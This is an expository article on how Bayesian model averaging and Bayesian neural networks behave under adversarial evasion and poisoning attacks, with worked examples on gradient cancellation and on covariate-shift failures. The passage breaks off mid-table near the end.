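# Bayesian model averaging under attack: how weighted averages of likelihoods fail when an adversary chooses the inputs

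## How averaging over models works and what an attacker can change

Bayesian model averaging makes predictions by averaging those of many models instead of relying on one. A model gets more weight if it seemed plausible beforehand and if it gave high probability to the data already seen. Statisticians often apply the method to a handful of competing regressions. Machine-learning researchers also apply it to neural networks, treating every possible setting of a network's parameters, often millions of numbers, as a separate model. They call a network whose parameters have a probability distribution instead of fixed values a Bayesian neural network (BNN).

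Averaging over models is appealing partly because it gives a measure of uncertainty. Where the models disagree about a new input, the training data have not settled the answer. Several researchers claimed that this also protects a BNN against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier err. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) tested and disputed that claim in *Attacking Bayes*. The formula for the average shows which quantities an attacker can change.

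### The posterior and the averaging integral

Write w for the parameters of a network and D for the training data, a list of inputs xᵢ with their correct answers yᵢ. Two ingredients go in. The prior, p(w), is a distribution that the modeller chooses before seeing any data, and it gives the initial plausibility of each setting. The likelihood, p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w), is the probability that the network with parameters w assigns to the answer actually observed for input i. Bayes' rule multiplies them:

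p(w | D) = p(w) ∏ᵢ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w) / ∫ p(w′) ∏ᵢ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w′) dw′

The result is the posterior. Its denominator is a constant that makes the posterior probabilities add up to one, and the product over observations rests on the assumption that they are independent once w is fixed. For a new input x, the prediction is then

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

The factor p(y | x, w) is a single network's prediction, and p(w | D) is that network's posterior weight. The integral sums their product over every setting of the parameters to give the averaged answer on the left-hand side, called the posterior predictive distribution. People dispute what goes into this equation, but the equation itself is uncontroversial because it follows from the sum and product rules of probability, as Wilson and Izmailov (2020) point out in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*.

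Suppose we have two models of a coin. Model A gives heads a probability of 0.8, model B gives it 0.4, and the prior weights them equally. If three tosses all come up heads, the likelihood is 0.8³ = 0.512 under A and 0.4³ = 0.064 under B, so A's posterior weight is 0.889 and B's is 0.111. The averaged probability of heads on the next toss is then 0.889 × 0.8 + 0.111 × 0.4, or about 0.756. After ten heads in a row, A's weight would be 0.999, and the average would almost equal A's prediction.

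Bayesian model averaging assumes that one setting of the parameters is correct, and it averages only because the data are too limited to identify which. As data accumulate, the posterior collapses onto a single hypothesis. Wilson and Izmailov contrast this with ensemble methods that combine models to build a richer one and do not collapse in this way. They also explain that averaging makes little difference when the posterior has a sharp peak and the networks under that peak give much the same prediction. In their view, modern neural networks are usually far from this condition, because many quite different settings fit the data about equally well. But whether averaging makes a difference also depends on the input. If all the plausible networks respond alike to an input, their average gives the same prediction as any one of them, however broad the posterior.

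### Two meanings of "weighted"

The posterior weight attaches to a model and multiplies its prediction. Statisticians also use "weight" for an exponent on the likelihood of a single training observation. Wang, Kucukelbir and Blei (2016), in *Robust Probabilistic Modeling with Bayesian Data Reweighting*, build their method on such exponents. If bᵢ is the likelihood weight of observation i, the posterior becomes proportional to

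p(w) ∏ᵢ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w)^bᵢ

If every bᵢ equals one, this is the ordinary posterior. An exponent of zero deletes the observation, an exponent of two counts it twice, and values between zero and one flatten its likelihood, so it discriminates less between models. In the coin example, giving the third toss an exponent of zero leaves two heads, and A's posterior weight drops from 0.889 to 0.8. Wang and colleagues treat the exponents as unknowns and infer them together with the parameters, so observations that fit the model badly, such as corrupted records, lose influence.

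Likelihood weights act during training and help determine the posterior weights, which act at prediction. (Neural-network researchers also call w itself "the weights"; "parameters" avoids the confusion.) A likelihood weight can directly discount a training record that an adversary has corrupted. But no exponent applies to the new input x, so likelihood weights affect the prediction for an altered input only through the posterior.

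### Splitting uncertainty into noise and disagreement

An averaged prediction of 50 per cent can come about in very different ways, and the usual measure of uncertainty separates them. It starts from entropy, H(p) = −∑ p log p, summed over the possible classes. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the maximum for two classes is log 2, or 0.693 nats. The decomposition is

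H[p(y | x, D)] = E_w[ H[p(y | x, w)] ] + I(y; w | x, D)

The left side is the entropy of the averaged prediction, which measures total uncertainty. The term E_w[…] averages the entropies of the individual models using the posterior weights. It gives the expected data (aleatoric) uncertainty, which is the noise that would remain even if we knew which model was right. The remainder is the mutual information between the answer and the parameters. It measures how much the models disagree, which is the epistemic uncertainty.

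*Uncertainty Decomposition in Bayesian Neural Networks with Latent Variables* (2017) made early use of this split for BNNs in active learning, where the task is to choose which data point to label next. The mutual information equals the expected drop in the posterior's entropy once the label is known. In *Logit Disagreement*, Raina (2025) equivalently describes it as the expected distance between the posterior after adding the labelled point and the posterior before. High disagreement therefore marks an input whose true label would be informative.

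For N models with equal weights, the result is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average of the N separate entropies. The table shows this calculation, in nats, for pairs of models and a question with two possible classes.

| Probability of the class under each model | Averaged prediction | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
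| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.673 | 0.020 |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

The pair of models at 0.9 and 0.1 gives the same averaged prediction and total entropy as the pair at 0.5 and 0.5. More training data could settle the disagreement in the first pair, because at most one of those models can be right. The models in the second pair agree that both classes are equally likely, so choosing between them would not help. The pair at 0.99 matters most when an adversary chooses the inputs, because the formula does not use the true label. If every model assigns 0.99 to the wrong class, both the total uncertainty and the disagreement are close to zero.

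Mutual information has known defects even without an adversary. In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) report the criticism that it stays low when models give diffuse but different predictions. For example, the models at 0.6 and 0.4 favour opposite classes, yet disagreement accounts for only 3 per cent of the total uncertainty. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites earlier proofs that mutual information need not reach its maximum under complete ignorance, and decomposes variance instead. For the pair at 0.9 and 0.1, this splits a total variance of 0.25 into 0.09 from noise and 0.16 from disagreement.

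Small ensembles have a further problem, because N models cannot produce every combination of expected entropy and disagreement, as Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) show in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*. Disagreement can never exceed the logarithm of N or of the number of classes, whichever is smaller. Once the expected entropy falls to log(2)/N or below, the two quantities also constrain each other. For example, if two models each put all their probability on one class, their disagreement is either zero, when they choose the same class, or 0.693, when they choose different ones. In the paper's experiments on small images, larger networks gave more accurate and more confident predictions, while disagreement's share of the total uncertainty shrank to about 20 per cent. Low measured disagreement can thus reflect the size of the networks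 or of the ensemble, which is a reason for some caution before treating it as a sign of knowledge.

### How the average gets computed

Nobody can evaluate the averaging integral exactly for a neural network, so the usual substitute is a plain average over J sampled settings, (1/J) ∑ⱼ p(y | x, wⱼ). The posterior weights are reflected in how often the sampling procedure visits each region. Methods differ in where the samples come from, and it matters which one an experiment used, because an attack that succeeds against a crude approximation may be exploiting the approximation rather than Bayesian averaging itself.

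Ordinary training, the baseline that averaging has to improve on, finds the maximum a posteriori (MAP) solution. This is the single setting with the highest posterior density, the w that maximises log p(D | w) + log p(w). *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) explains that the second term is a regulariser, which with a Gaussian prior penalises large parameters and drives those that do not improve the fit towards zero. Using the MAP solution replaces the posterior in the integral with a spike at one point, so the result contains no disagreement between models.

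Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) is at the other extreme. It explores the space of parameters by simulating a physical trajectory, and the distribution of its samples approaches the true posterior the longer it runs. Researchers therefore treat it as the reference. But it requires so much computation that Feng and colleagues put its practical limit at networks of a few hundred thousand parameters. Running it on small image classifiers took Izmailov and colleagues several hours on eight graphics processors.

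Variational inference turns the problem into optimisation. The modeller picks a convenient family of distributions and searches it for the member q(w) closest to the posterior, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The common version uses an independent Gaussian for each parameter, which doubles the number of quantities to learn and ignores all correlation between parameters. It also tends to settle around one peak of a posterior that has many, and Gillis and Trappenberg say that it systematically underestimates epistemic uncertainty as a result. A newer variant, function-space variational inference, optimises over the functions that the network computes instead of over its parameters. Feng and colleagues regard it as the state of the art among approximations.

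Monte Carlo dropout takes even less computation. Dropout switches off a random subset of a network's units at each training step to prevent overfitting. Monte Carlo dropout leaves this on when the trained network is used and runs the same input through it repeatedly to get a spread of predictions. Mathematically, this is variational inference with a family in which each parameter setting is the trained network with some units removed. The sampled networks are therefore similar, and their predictions tend to differ too little, especially far from the training data.

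A deep ensemble consists of several networks, commonly five, that start from different random parameters and train separately. Its inventors presented it as a non-Bayesian method. Wilson and Izmailov argue that it approximates the averaging integral, often better than methods labelled Bayesian, because separate training runs end at different peaks of the posterior and contribute different functions. They tested this on a regression problem small enough for 200 HMC runs to give a near-exact answer. Fifty independently trained networks came close to that answer, including its wide uncertainty in the gaps between clusters of data. Variational inference was far too confident in those gaps, and drawing more samples from it did not help because they came from the same peak. This is good evidence, but only about one toy problem, and nothing guarantees that the ensemble's equal weights match the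 posterior's. Gillis and Trappenberg call deep ensembles the de facto gold standard for measuring uncertainty, but add that their advantage shrinks once the individual members are well calibrated.

### What an attacker can reach

The modeller does not control two parts of the averaging integral, the new input x and the training data D, and the standard classes of attack correspond to these. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives a taxonomy of such attacks. In an evasion attack, the adversary alters x when the model is already in use. This changes each model's prediction p(y | x, w) but not the posterior weights. In a data poisoning attack, the adversary inserts or modifies training records, which changes the posterior weights p(w | D). Backdoor attacks require changing both D and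 x, because the adversary plants a pattern in the training data and later adds the same pattern to an input.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, which for a Bayesian model means the model, its prior and its posterior (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025, *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*). A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Assuming white-box access is generous to the attacker, but it suits a test of whether averaging itself provides protection, because that protection should hold even when the attacker can draw samples from the posterior.

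Evasion would be trivial if the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, so researchers impose a perturbation limit ε. The attacker changes the input x to x + η, and under the most common rule no component of η may exceed ε in absolute value. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.1, each pixel may change by at most a tenth of the full range. Arce and colleagues limit the Euclidean length of η instead. Within the limit, the attacker looks for the η that maximizes the loss, which is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the true label.

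The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(ŷ(x), y))

Here ŷ(x) is the classifier's prediction, L is the loss, and the gradient ∇ₓL measures how the loss changes with each pixel. FGSM moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. To a first approximation, the loss grows by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient, so thousands of changes too small to notice can add up to a large effect. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps, often 10, 20 or 40 of them, recomputing the gradient each time and moving the input back within the limit if a step takes it outside. PGD usually finds stronger attacks than the single step because the loss is nonlinear. Both methods need an informative gradient and stall where it vanishes.

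An attacker can try to raise either the loss of a BNN's averaged prediction or the average of the models' separate losses. With a single network, the two are the same. Feng and colleagues note that the second objective is weaker for the usual loss functions. For example, suppose the two models from the table give the true label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The loss of the averaged prediction is −log 0.5 = 0.693, and the average of the two losses is 1.204. If the attacker lowers the 0.1 to 0.001, the average loss nearly triples to 3.507, but the averaged probability of the true label only falls from 0.5 to 0.45. An attacker who follows the average loss can therefore waste the whole perturbation on a model that was already wrong. The gradient of the averaged prediction's loss avoids this because it weights each model's gradient by the probability that model still gives the true label, here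 0.9 and 0.1. Testing a BNN with the weaker objective can make it look more robust than it is.

An attacker's most obvious target is the label. Robust accuracy measures the share of attacked inputs that the classifier still gets right. A second target is the reported uncertainty, which matters in selective prediction, where a system answers only when its uncertainty is at or below a threshold τ and otherwise rejects the input, perhaps passing it to a human. Feng and colleagues use total entropy as the uncertainty measure and score a system over a range of thresholds. An attacker can lower the uncertainty on an input that the system should reject, or raise it on a harmless input until the system rejects it.

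Arce and colleagues turn both aims into optimisation problems. In one, the attacker changes x so that an expectation under the posterior predictive distribution, such as its mean, is as close as possible to a chosen value. In the other, the attacker specifies an entire distribution and changes x until the posterior predictive distribution resembles it. In Bayesian linear regression, for example, the prediction for x is a normal distribution with mean xᵀμ and variance xᵀΣx + σ², where μ and Σ are the posterior mean and covariance of the coefficients and σ² is the noise variance. The attacker cannot change σ², but the mean and the term xᵀΣx, which carries all of the epistemic uncertainty, both depend on x. A single change to the input can therefore shift both the prediction and the model's confidence in it.

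The remaining target is the posterior itself. Arce and colleagues cite white-box poisoning attacks by Carreau and colleagues that target posterior inference rather than any particular prediction. In the coin example, model A had a posterior weight of 0.889 after three genuine heads. If an adversary adds two invented tails to the record, the likelihoods become 0.0205 under A and 0.0230 under B, A's weight falls to 0.47, and the predicted probability of heads drops from 0.756 to 0.588. Bayes' rule is still applied correctly, but two of the five tosses are invented. The poisoned weights affect the prediction for every later toss, whereas an evasion attacker has to alter each input separately.

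## The case that averaging protects against chosen inputs

The claim that averaging protects against chosen inputs concerns evasion attacks, not poisoning. The most general argument for it depends only on the rules of probability, so it is not specific to neural networks.

### Four conditions for a correct belief

For any input x and training data D, the sum and product rules give

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w, D) p(w | x, D) dw

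Model averaging simplifies this by dropping D from the first factor and x from the second. The result is still the correct belief about y if four conditions hold:

1. Correct specification: some setting w* of the parameters is the process that produces the answers, at every input that might come up and not only at inputs like those in the training data.
2. Correct prior: p(w) expresses exactly what there was to know about w* before the training data arrived.
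3. Exact inference: the modeller computes the posterior and the integral without approximation.
4. Uninformative choice: whoever chose x knew nothing about w* beyond what the prior and D contain, so that p(w | x, D) = p(w | D).

Under these conditions, it does not matter that an adversary picked the input. A white-box attacker may search a billion inputs for the strangest prediction, but the search uses only information the modeller already has, so the result gives no new evidence about w*. If the average gives an answer a probability of 0.95 at the chosen input, that answer is correct in 95 per cent of the situations consistent with the training data.

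Averaging protects only against confident errors. An attacker can still look for inputs where the average is split evenly between two classes, and the system will get half of them wrong. If the system answers only when the average gives some class a probability of at least 0.95, then in expectation it will be wrong on at most one answer in twenty, however the attacker searches.

The average is correct only if the choice of input is uninformative about which model is true. Suppose the posterior gives model A a weight of 0.9 and model B a weight of 0.1, and on one input they predict opposite classes with certainty. The average gives A's class a probability of 0.9. An attacker who does not know which model is true gains nothing by submitting this input. But if the attacker does know, and submits it every time B is true and only one time in ten when A is true, then receiving the input is evidence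 for B, whose weight should rise to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.09) = 0.526. The correct probability of A's class is then 0.474, but the average is still 0.9.

Attackers in experiments do know something of this kind, namely the true label of the image they start from. But if the posterior already predicts that label with near certainty, knowing it adds almost nothing to D. Attackers also rely on slight pixel changes leaving the true label unchanged, but the modeller knows this too, so a correct prior would include it. If attackers can still make a BNN assign probability 0.95 to the wrong class on most of the images they alter, the cause is more likely to be the specification, the prior or the inference than the attackers' knowledge.

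### Disagreement away from the training data

Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, argued that a model should usually be uncertain about an altered image. Every network with high posterior probability matches the training labels. Away from the training inputs, the data don't constrain the networks, so each makes a rather arbitrary prediction. Their average then moves towards equal probabilities, and the mutual information rises. An attack that pushes an image out of the region where natural images lie should therefore raise the reported uncertainty as it changes the prediction. Gal and Smith built a synthetic set of digits for which they could calculate the probability density of any image. The density fell as an attack progressed, and HMC samples disagreed more where the density was lower.

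A toy example shows the mechanism. Suppose each input has an ordinary feature u and a feature s that is zero throughout the training data. At some value of u, the data establish log-odds of 3 for class 1 (a probability of 0.953). Two networks fit the data equally well, one with log-odds 3 + s and the other with 3 − s, and a symmetric prior gives them equal posterior weight. The table shows each network's probability for class 1 as an attacker increases s.

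| s | Network 3 + s | Network 3 − s | Average | Disagreement (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.953 | 0.953 | 0.953 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.993 | 0.731 | 0.862 | 0.090 |
| 4 | 0.999 | 0.269 | 0.634 | 0.362 |
| 6 | 1.000 | 0.047 | 0.524 | 0.596 |

At s = 6 the attacker has completely fooled the network 3 − s, but the average never falls below one half, however large s becomes, and the disagreement approaches its maximum of 0.693. Both results depend on the equal weights. If the prior had favoured 3 − s by nine to one, the average at s = 6 would be 0.143, and no amount of training data with s = 0 would correct it.

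Gal and Smith turned the intuition into a theorem about idealised BNNs. They count an input as adversarial only if the classifier is confident about it, for example by giving one class a probability above 0.9. The input may be a "garbage" image far from all the training data, or a confidently classified image altered slightly so that the classifier confidently puts it in a different class. Their definition is narrower than the one used for robust accuracy, which also counts low-confidence errors.

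The theorem has two conditions. First, the architecture must be invariant to every transformation that leaves the labels unchanged, such as shifting a digit sideways. Each network in the average then gives the correct label a probability of one on every training input and every transformed copy of it, which is possible only if no training input carries both labels. Second, outside small balls around those inputs and their copies, the uncertainty, measured by mutual information, must exceed the entropy of a prediction at the confidence threshold, which is 0.325 nats for a threshold of 0.9.

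The proof divides the input space into the balls and everything else. The averaged prediction is continuous and equals exactly one or zero at the centre of each ball, so within some distance of the centre it stays above 0.9 or below 0.1, on the correct side. This distance sets the ball's radius. Outside the balls, the total entropy is at least as large as the mutual information and therefore exceeds 0.325 nats, which forces the prediction between 0.1 and 0.9. Confident predictions therefore occur only inside the balls, where they are correct.

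The proof works, but its condition on uncertainty nearly assumes the conclusion. Gal and Smith concede that they have not shown that any such BNN exists, and that some architectures raise their uncertainty too slowly or not at all. The rate is easiest to see in a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. BNNs with Gaussian priors become Gaussian processes in the limit of infinitely wide layers. With one noiseless training point and the common squared-exponential kernel, the variance at distance r from that point is a fraction 1 − exp(−r²/ℓ²) of its prior value, where the lengthscale ℓ sets how quickly the functions vary. That fraction is 1 per cent at a distance of 0.1ℓ and 63 per cent at ℓ. Changing each of the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit by 0.1 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 2.8. How much the uncertainty rises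 over that distance depends on ℓ, and therefore on the prior.

The invariance condition prevents a model from being robust merely by abstaining. Gal and Smith illustrate it with Gilmer and colleagues' dataset of two concentric high-dimensional spheres, one for each class. An ordinary network trained on 50 million points still made errors on the spheres, and an attacker could find them. An idealised BNN without built-in invariances would make no confident errors there, but it would abstain on nearly every point outside its training set. With rotation invariance built into the architecture, one training point from each sphere is enough to classify every point on both. Averaging then makes the model uncertain off the spheres, where a single rotation-invariant network could still be confidently wrong because no training procedure can cover all the points that are not data.

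Nobody can list every label-preserving transformation of photographs. Gal and Smith take the low uncertainty of image classifiers on ordinary test images as evidence that existing architectures capture enough of these transformations. But they conclude that BNNs need better approximate inference, because Monte Carlo dropout left "holes" far from the data where it showed no disagreement but HMC did.

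### Gradients that cancel in the average

Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) objected in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* that it was unclear how to check the required invariances in practice. They argued instead that averaging over the posterior protects by removing the gradient that FGSM and PGD follow.

Their argument is about the data manifold, the surface on which all possible data lie. An image of a digit has 784 pixel values, but most combinations of values look like noise, so the digits plausibly occupy a surface with far fewer dimensions. The argument has five steps:

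1. A wide enough network that trains to convergence on unlimited data reaches zero loss at every point of the surface. Carbone and colleagues take this from earlier proofs about gradient descent.
2. Since the loss is zero all along the surface, it has no slope in any direction that stays on the surface. If the data filled the whole input space around x, the gradient at x would be zero and a gradient attack could not start. Vulnerability therefore requires a surface with fewer dimensions than the input space, and any gradient that remains is at right angles to it.
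3. The training data contain no information about a network's behaviour off the surface. All networks that agree on the surface have the same likelihood, and under a flat prior they have the same posterior weight.
4. For any network with gradient v at x, another network exists that agrees with it everywhere on the surface and has gradient −v at x. To construct it, one adds a smooth function that is zero on the surface and outside a small ball around x but has the right slope at x. A wide enough network can represent the sum.
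5. In the average over the posterior, v and −v cancel, so E_w[∇ₓL(x, w)] = 0 at almost every point x on the surface.

In the toy example, 3 + s and 3 − s are such a pair at s = 0. Each network remains as easy to attack as before, so the protection comes entirely from the averaging. The networks must also differ at right angles to the surface. Carbone and colleagues therefore expect no protection from bootstrap ensembles, whose members train on random resamples of the data, because resampling makes the members differ only along the surface.

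They supported the argument with measurements. On a two-dimensional dataset, the expected gradient shrank as they added hidden units and training points. On images of digits and clothing, the gradients of single sampled networks were far from zero, while the average over 100 samples was close to it. Some of that decline would occur anyway, since averaging 100 independent random vectors with mean zero reduces their typical size to a tenth. The measurements are consistent with a true mean of zero or with a small nonzero mean hidden by sampling noise.

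The argument has two weak points. First, if a smooth, nonnegative loss is zero at x, its gradient there is already zero in each network, before any averaging. With squared error, for example, the gradient is 2(f − y)∇f, which vanishes when the output f equals the label y. The relevant quantity is therefore ∇f, the slope of the output, which can be large even at a perfect fit. Second, finding a partner with the opposite gradient for each network does not show that networks with gradient v and networks with gradient −v have the same total posterior probability. Without that, the gradients need not cancel across the whole posterior.

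### The proof for flat surfaces

Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2025), largely the same group, acknowledge in a later journal article, *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, that cancellation requires equal posterior probability on both sides. They call the 2020 result a conjecture, although the earlier paper presented it as a theorem, and they prove a version of it for the slope of the output.

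The proof uses the Gaussian-process limit. After training on N points, the mean prediction of a Gaussian process is

m(x) = ∑ᵢ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

Here the kernel K gives the prior covariance of the outputs at two inputs, and the coefficients αᵢ depend on the training data but not on x. If the data lie in a linear subspace and K is a function g of the inner product x·xᵢ, then the slope of K along any direction v orthogonal to the subspace is g′(x·xᵢ)(v·xᵢ). This is zero because xᵢ lies in the subspace, so every term of the sum has zero slope along v, and so does the mean. Kernels of wide, fully connected networks also depend on x·x, but its slope along v is 2(v·x), which is zero for any x in the subspace.

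The reason is a mirror symmetry. Reflecting the input space across the sheet changes neither the training data nor the prior, so every function has the same posterior weight as its mirror image, which slopes the opposite way off the sheet. The 2020 argument lacked this equality.

| Assumption | 2020 argument | Journal proof |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the network | Infinite | Infinite |
| Amount of training data | Infinite | Any |
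| Prior on the parameters | Flat, or a wide Gaussian | Independent Gaussians |
| Shape of the data surface | Smooth almost everywhere | Linear subspace |
| Fit to the data | Zero loss on the whole surface | None for slopes off the surface |
| Posterior | Exact | Exact |

With finite data, the average may still have a slope along the surface, which an attacker can follow to other points on the surface. Only a small loss over the whole surface removes that slope as well. The proof covers regression and two-class classification, though for classification it concerns the function underlying the probabilities.

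The flatness assumption restricts the result most, because researchers don't expect photographs to lie in a linear subspace. Bortolussi and colleagues need it so that a single direction is at right angles to all the training points. They expect the cancellation to hold approximately on curved surfaces, since with many kernels only nearby training points influence a prediction, and a smooth surface is nearly flat over short distances. This is plausible, but they do not prove it or bound the error.

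### From a point on the surface to a point off it

Even when all its assumptions hold, the theorem covers only the slope of the average at points on the data surface. An evasion attack usually ends at a point off the surface, and a zero slope at the start does not determine the prediction at the end. If all the plausible networks in the toy example had log-odds close to 3 − s², they would fit the training data perfectly, have zero slope at s = 0 and satisfy the mirror symmetry. But at s = 3 their log-odds would be about −6, so the average would give class 1 a probability of about 0.0025, and the networks would hardly disagree. Only a prior that makes such networks improbable could exclude this.

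An attacker could find that point fairly easily. PGD stays put if it starts exactly at s = 0, but if it starts randomly at s = 0.5, the log-odds have a slope of −1 there and it can descend. An attacker can also try larger values of s without using gradients. Bortolussi and colleagues state that their guarantee covers only gradient-based attacks. They also tested a gradient-free attack, but it estimates the gradient from small differences between outputs, so a vanishing gradient hampers it in much the same way.

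Their own regression example shows that the result is local. The data lay on the line x₁ = x₂ in a plane, and they measured the slope at right angles to the line for a Gaussian process, a BNN sampled with HMC and an ordinary network. On the line, the expected slope was zero for the Gaussian process and close to zero for the BNN. Off the line, it was not generally zero, and its size depended heavily on the noise level the modeller assumed. The slopes of individual functions varied even on the line, so the robustness exists only in expectation.

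In finite networks the gradients never cancel perfectly. FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, so even a tiny gradient produces a full-sized perturbation, and the attack can work if those signs are informative. Carbone and colleagues recognised this, so they also tested the attacks directly and reported high robust accuracies, which Feng and colleagues later re-evaluated.

The 2020 theorem also concerns the average of the networks' separate losses, which is the weaker of the two objectives an attacker can use. At points on the surface, the two objectives have the same gradient because every network gives the true label a probability of one. Away from the surface, the networks' probabilities differ, so the gradients differ too.

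Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022) made their claims more cautious between the preprint and the journal version. In the preprint, they expected averaging to provide "considerable protection" outside the infinite limit. In the journal version, they say it is reasonable to expect that it often can. They also suggested in the preprint that variational inference may provide good protection, but in the journal version they make this depend on the quality of the approximation. The central proofs are essentially the same. However, the journal version omits the preprint's admission that no rigorous diagnostic shows how near a given network is to the limit, and it offers no such diagnostic.

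The article cites critics who had fooled detectors based on a BNN's uncertainty, and it presents formal verification and adversarial training as responses to that problem. The journal accepted it in March 2024, and it does not cite or address *Attacking Bayes*, by Feng and colleagues.

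## Failure where the training data leave parameters undetermined

The case for averaging relies on the freedom of networks that fit the training data to differ on inputs away from it. Izmailov and colleagues found that the same freedom can make the average much less accurate than a single network under covariate shift, where the inputs change between training and use but the relation between input and answer stays the same. Ordinary noise, blur or fog caused the loss of accuracy in their experiments, which had no adversary.

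### Always-black pixels

MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits, each a 28 × 28 pixel image. Some pixels near the border are black, with intensity zero, in all 60,000 training images. In a fully connected network, each neuron in the first layer multiplies every pixel by its own parameter, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function, usually the ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

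Let w be the parameter that connects an always-black pixel to one of these neurons, and let v stand for all the other parameters. In every training image w multiplies zero, so the likelihood is the same whatever value w has. If the prior treats w as independent of v, Bayes' rule gives

p(w, v | D) = p(w) p(v | D)

If a border pixel is black in every training digit, the posterior of its weight w is exactly its prior, and more digits with black borders would not change it. MAP training sets w to zero because a zero-mean Gaussian prior is highest there. If noise later brightens the pixel, the MAP solution's prediction does not change, but each network in the Bayesian average multiplies the new brightness by a value of w drawn from the prior and passes the result to later layers.

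This failure violates the condition on the prior, one of the four conditions for a correct belief. Giving every parameter the same independent Gaussian prior assumes that a border pixel matters as much as a central one, which is implausible for handwritten digits. The range of models is wide enough, since it contains the MAP solution, which copes with the corrupted images. But the MAP solution's zero weights on border pixels are also only a guess. If a mark in the corner did change the meaning of a digit, the MAP solution would misread the digit with unchanged confidence, whereas the networks in the average would probably disagree with one another.

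### From single pixels to any linear dependency

The same problem arises when pixels vary but are redundant, so deleting the dead pixels does not fully remove it. Suppose two neighbouring pixels x₁ and x₂ are equal in every training image. A neuron's sum then contains w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = (w₁ + w₂)x₁, so the data can determine w₁ + w₂ but give no information about w₁ − w₂. With independent Gaussian priors of equal variance, the posterior of that difference equals its prior. If a corrupted image has x₁ − x₂ = δ, the neuron's sum contains an extra term (w₁ − w₂)δ/2, which is random across the networks in the average. The MAP solution has w₁ = w₂, because an equal split minimises w₁² + w₂² for any given total, so the extra term is zero.

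Izmailov and colleagues prove the general version for training inputs that all satisfy the same linear equation, ∑ᵢ cᵢxᵢ = c₀, and so lie on a hyperplane in the input space. They assume that all first-layer parameters have independent Gaussian priors with variance α², and they scale the constants cᵢ and c₀ so that their squares sum to one. For each first-layer neuron with weights wᵢ and bias b, the combination ∑ᵢ cᵢwᵢ − c₀b then has the posterior N(0, α²), the same as its prior, and the MAP solution sets it to zero.

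The proof reduces this to the case of the dead pixel. It treats the bias as the parameter of an extra input that always equals one, then rotates the coordinates until the first axis points along the constants. The rotation leaves a Gaussian prior with equal variances unchanged. The first rotated input is zero for every training example, so it acts as an always-black pixel, although it may combine hundreds of real ones.

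Convolutional networks need a separate argument because their first layer applies a small filter, here 5 × 5 pixels, at every position in the image. A parameter that is multiplied by a black pixel at the border is also multiplied by bright ones in the middle. But if every 5 × 5 patch in the training images satisfies the same linear equation, the matching combination of filter parameters keeps its prior distribution. This explains why some corruptions do more harm than others. Moving a digit sideways barely changes its patches, whereas random noise breaks every linear equation that the patches satisfied.

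Real data seldom satisfy such an equation exactly, but a direction in which they hardly vary behaves in nearly the same way. Linear regression gives a rough guide. If n training inputs have variance s² along some direction and the noise variance is σ², the posterior variance of the parameter along that direction is

1 / (1/α² + n s²/σ²)

With n = 60,000, α² = 0.01 and σ² = 1, the posterior variance is half the prior variance when s² is about 0.0017, and close to the prior variance when s² is well below that. To check this in real networks, Izmailov and colleagues projected first-layer parameters onto the principal components of the training images, directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. Along the low-variance components, the HMC samples almost exactly matched the prior, while the MAP solution was close to zero.

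Small training sets leave many more directions undetermined. Fifty images span at most 50 of the 784 dimensions of an MNIST digit, which leaves at least 734 undetermined, and an ordinary test image will have some component along them. A fully connected network trained on 50 images scored 53.4 per cent with the HMC average and 66.4 per cent with MAP. With 100 images the scores were 65.4 and 74.3 per cent. With 1,000 images both methods scored about 90 per cent, presumably because the test images hardly varied along the directions that still showed no variation in training.

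The same failure can occur deeper in a network. A neuron that outputs zero for every training image acts as a dead pixel for the next layer. In networks that multiply their inputs, a product that is constant across the training data has the same effect as a constant sum.

### One neuron

Bortolussi and colleagues also assumed that training inputs lie on a flat sheet when they proved that the average has no slope off the sheet. An example with a single neuron shows that the two results are compatible, though they may look contradictory.

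Suppose a neuron's sum is a = 1 for a training image, and let d be the brightness of a pixel that was always black. Its parameter w has a posterior equal to its prior, here N(0, 1). The sum a + wd is then normal with mean a and standard deviation |d|, and the average output after the ReLU is

E[ReLU(a + wd)] = a Φ(a/|d|) + |d| φ(a/|d|)

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ its cumulative probability. Differentiating this for positive d makes most terms cancel and leaves a slope of φ(a/d).

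| Brightness d | Average output | Slope of the average | Share of sampled neurons switched off | MAP output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 1 |
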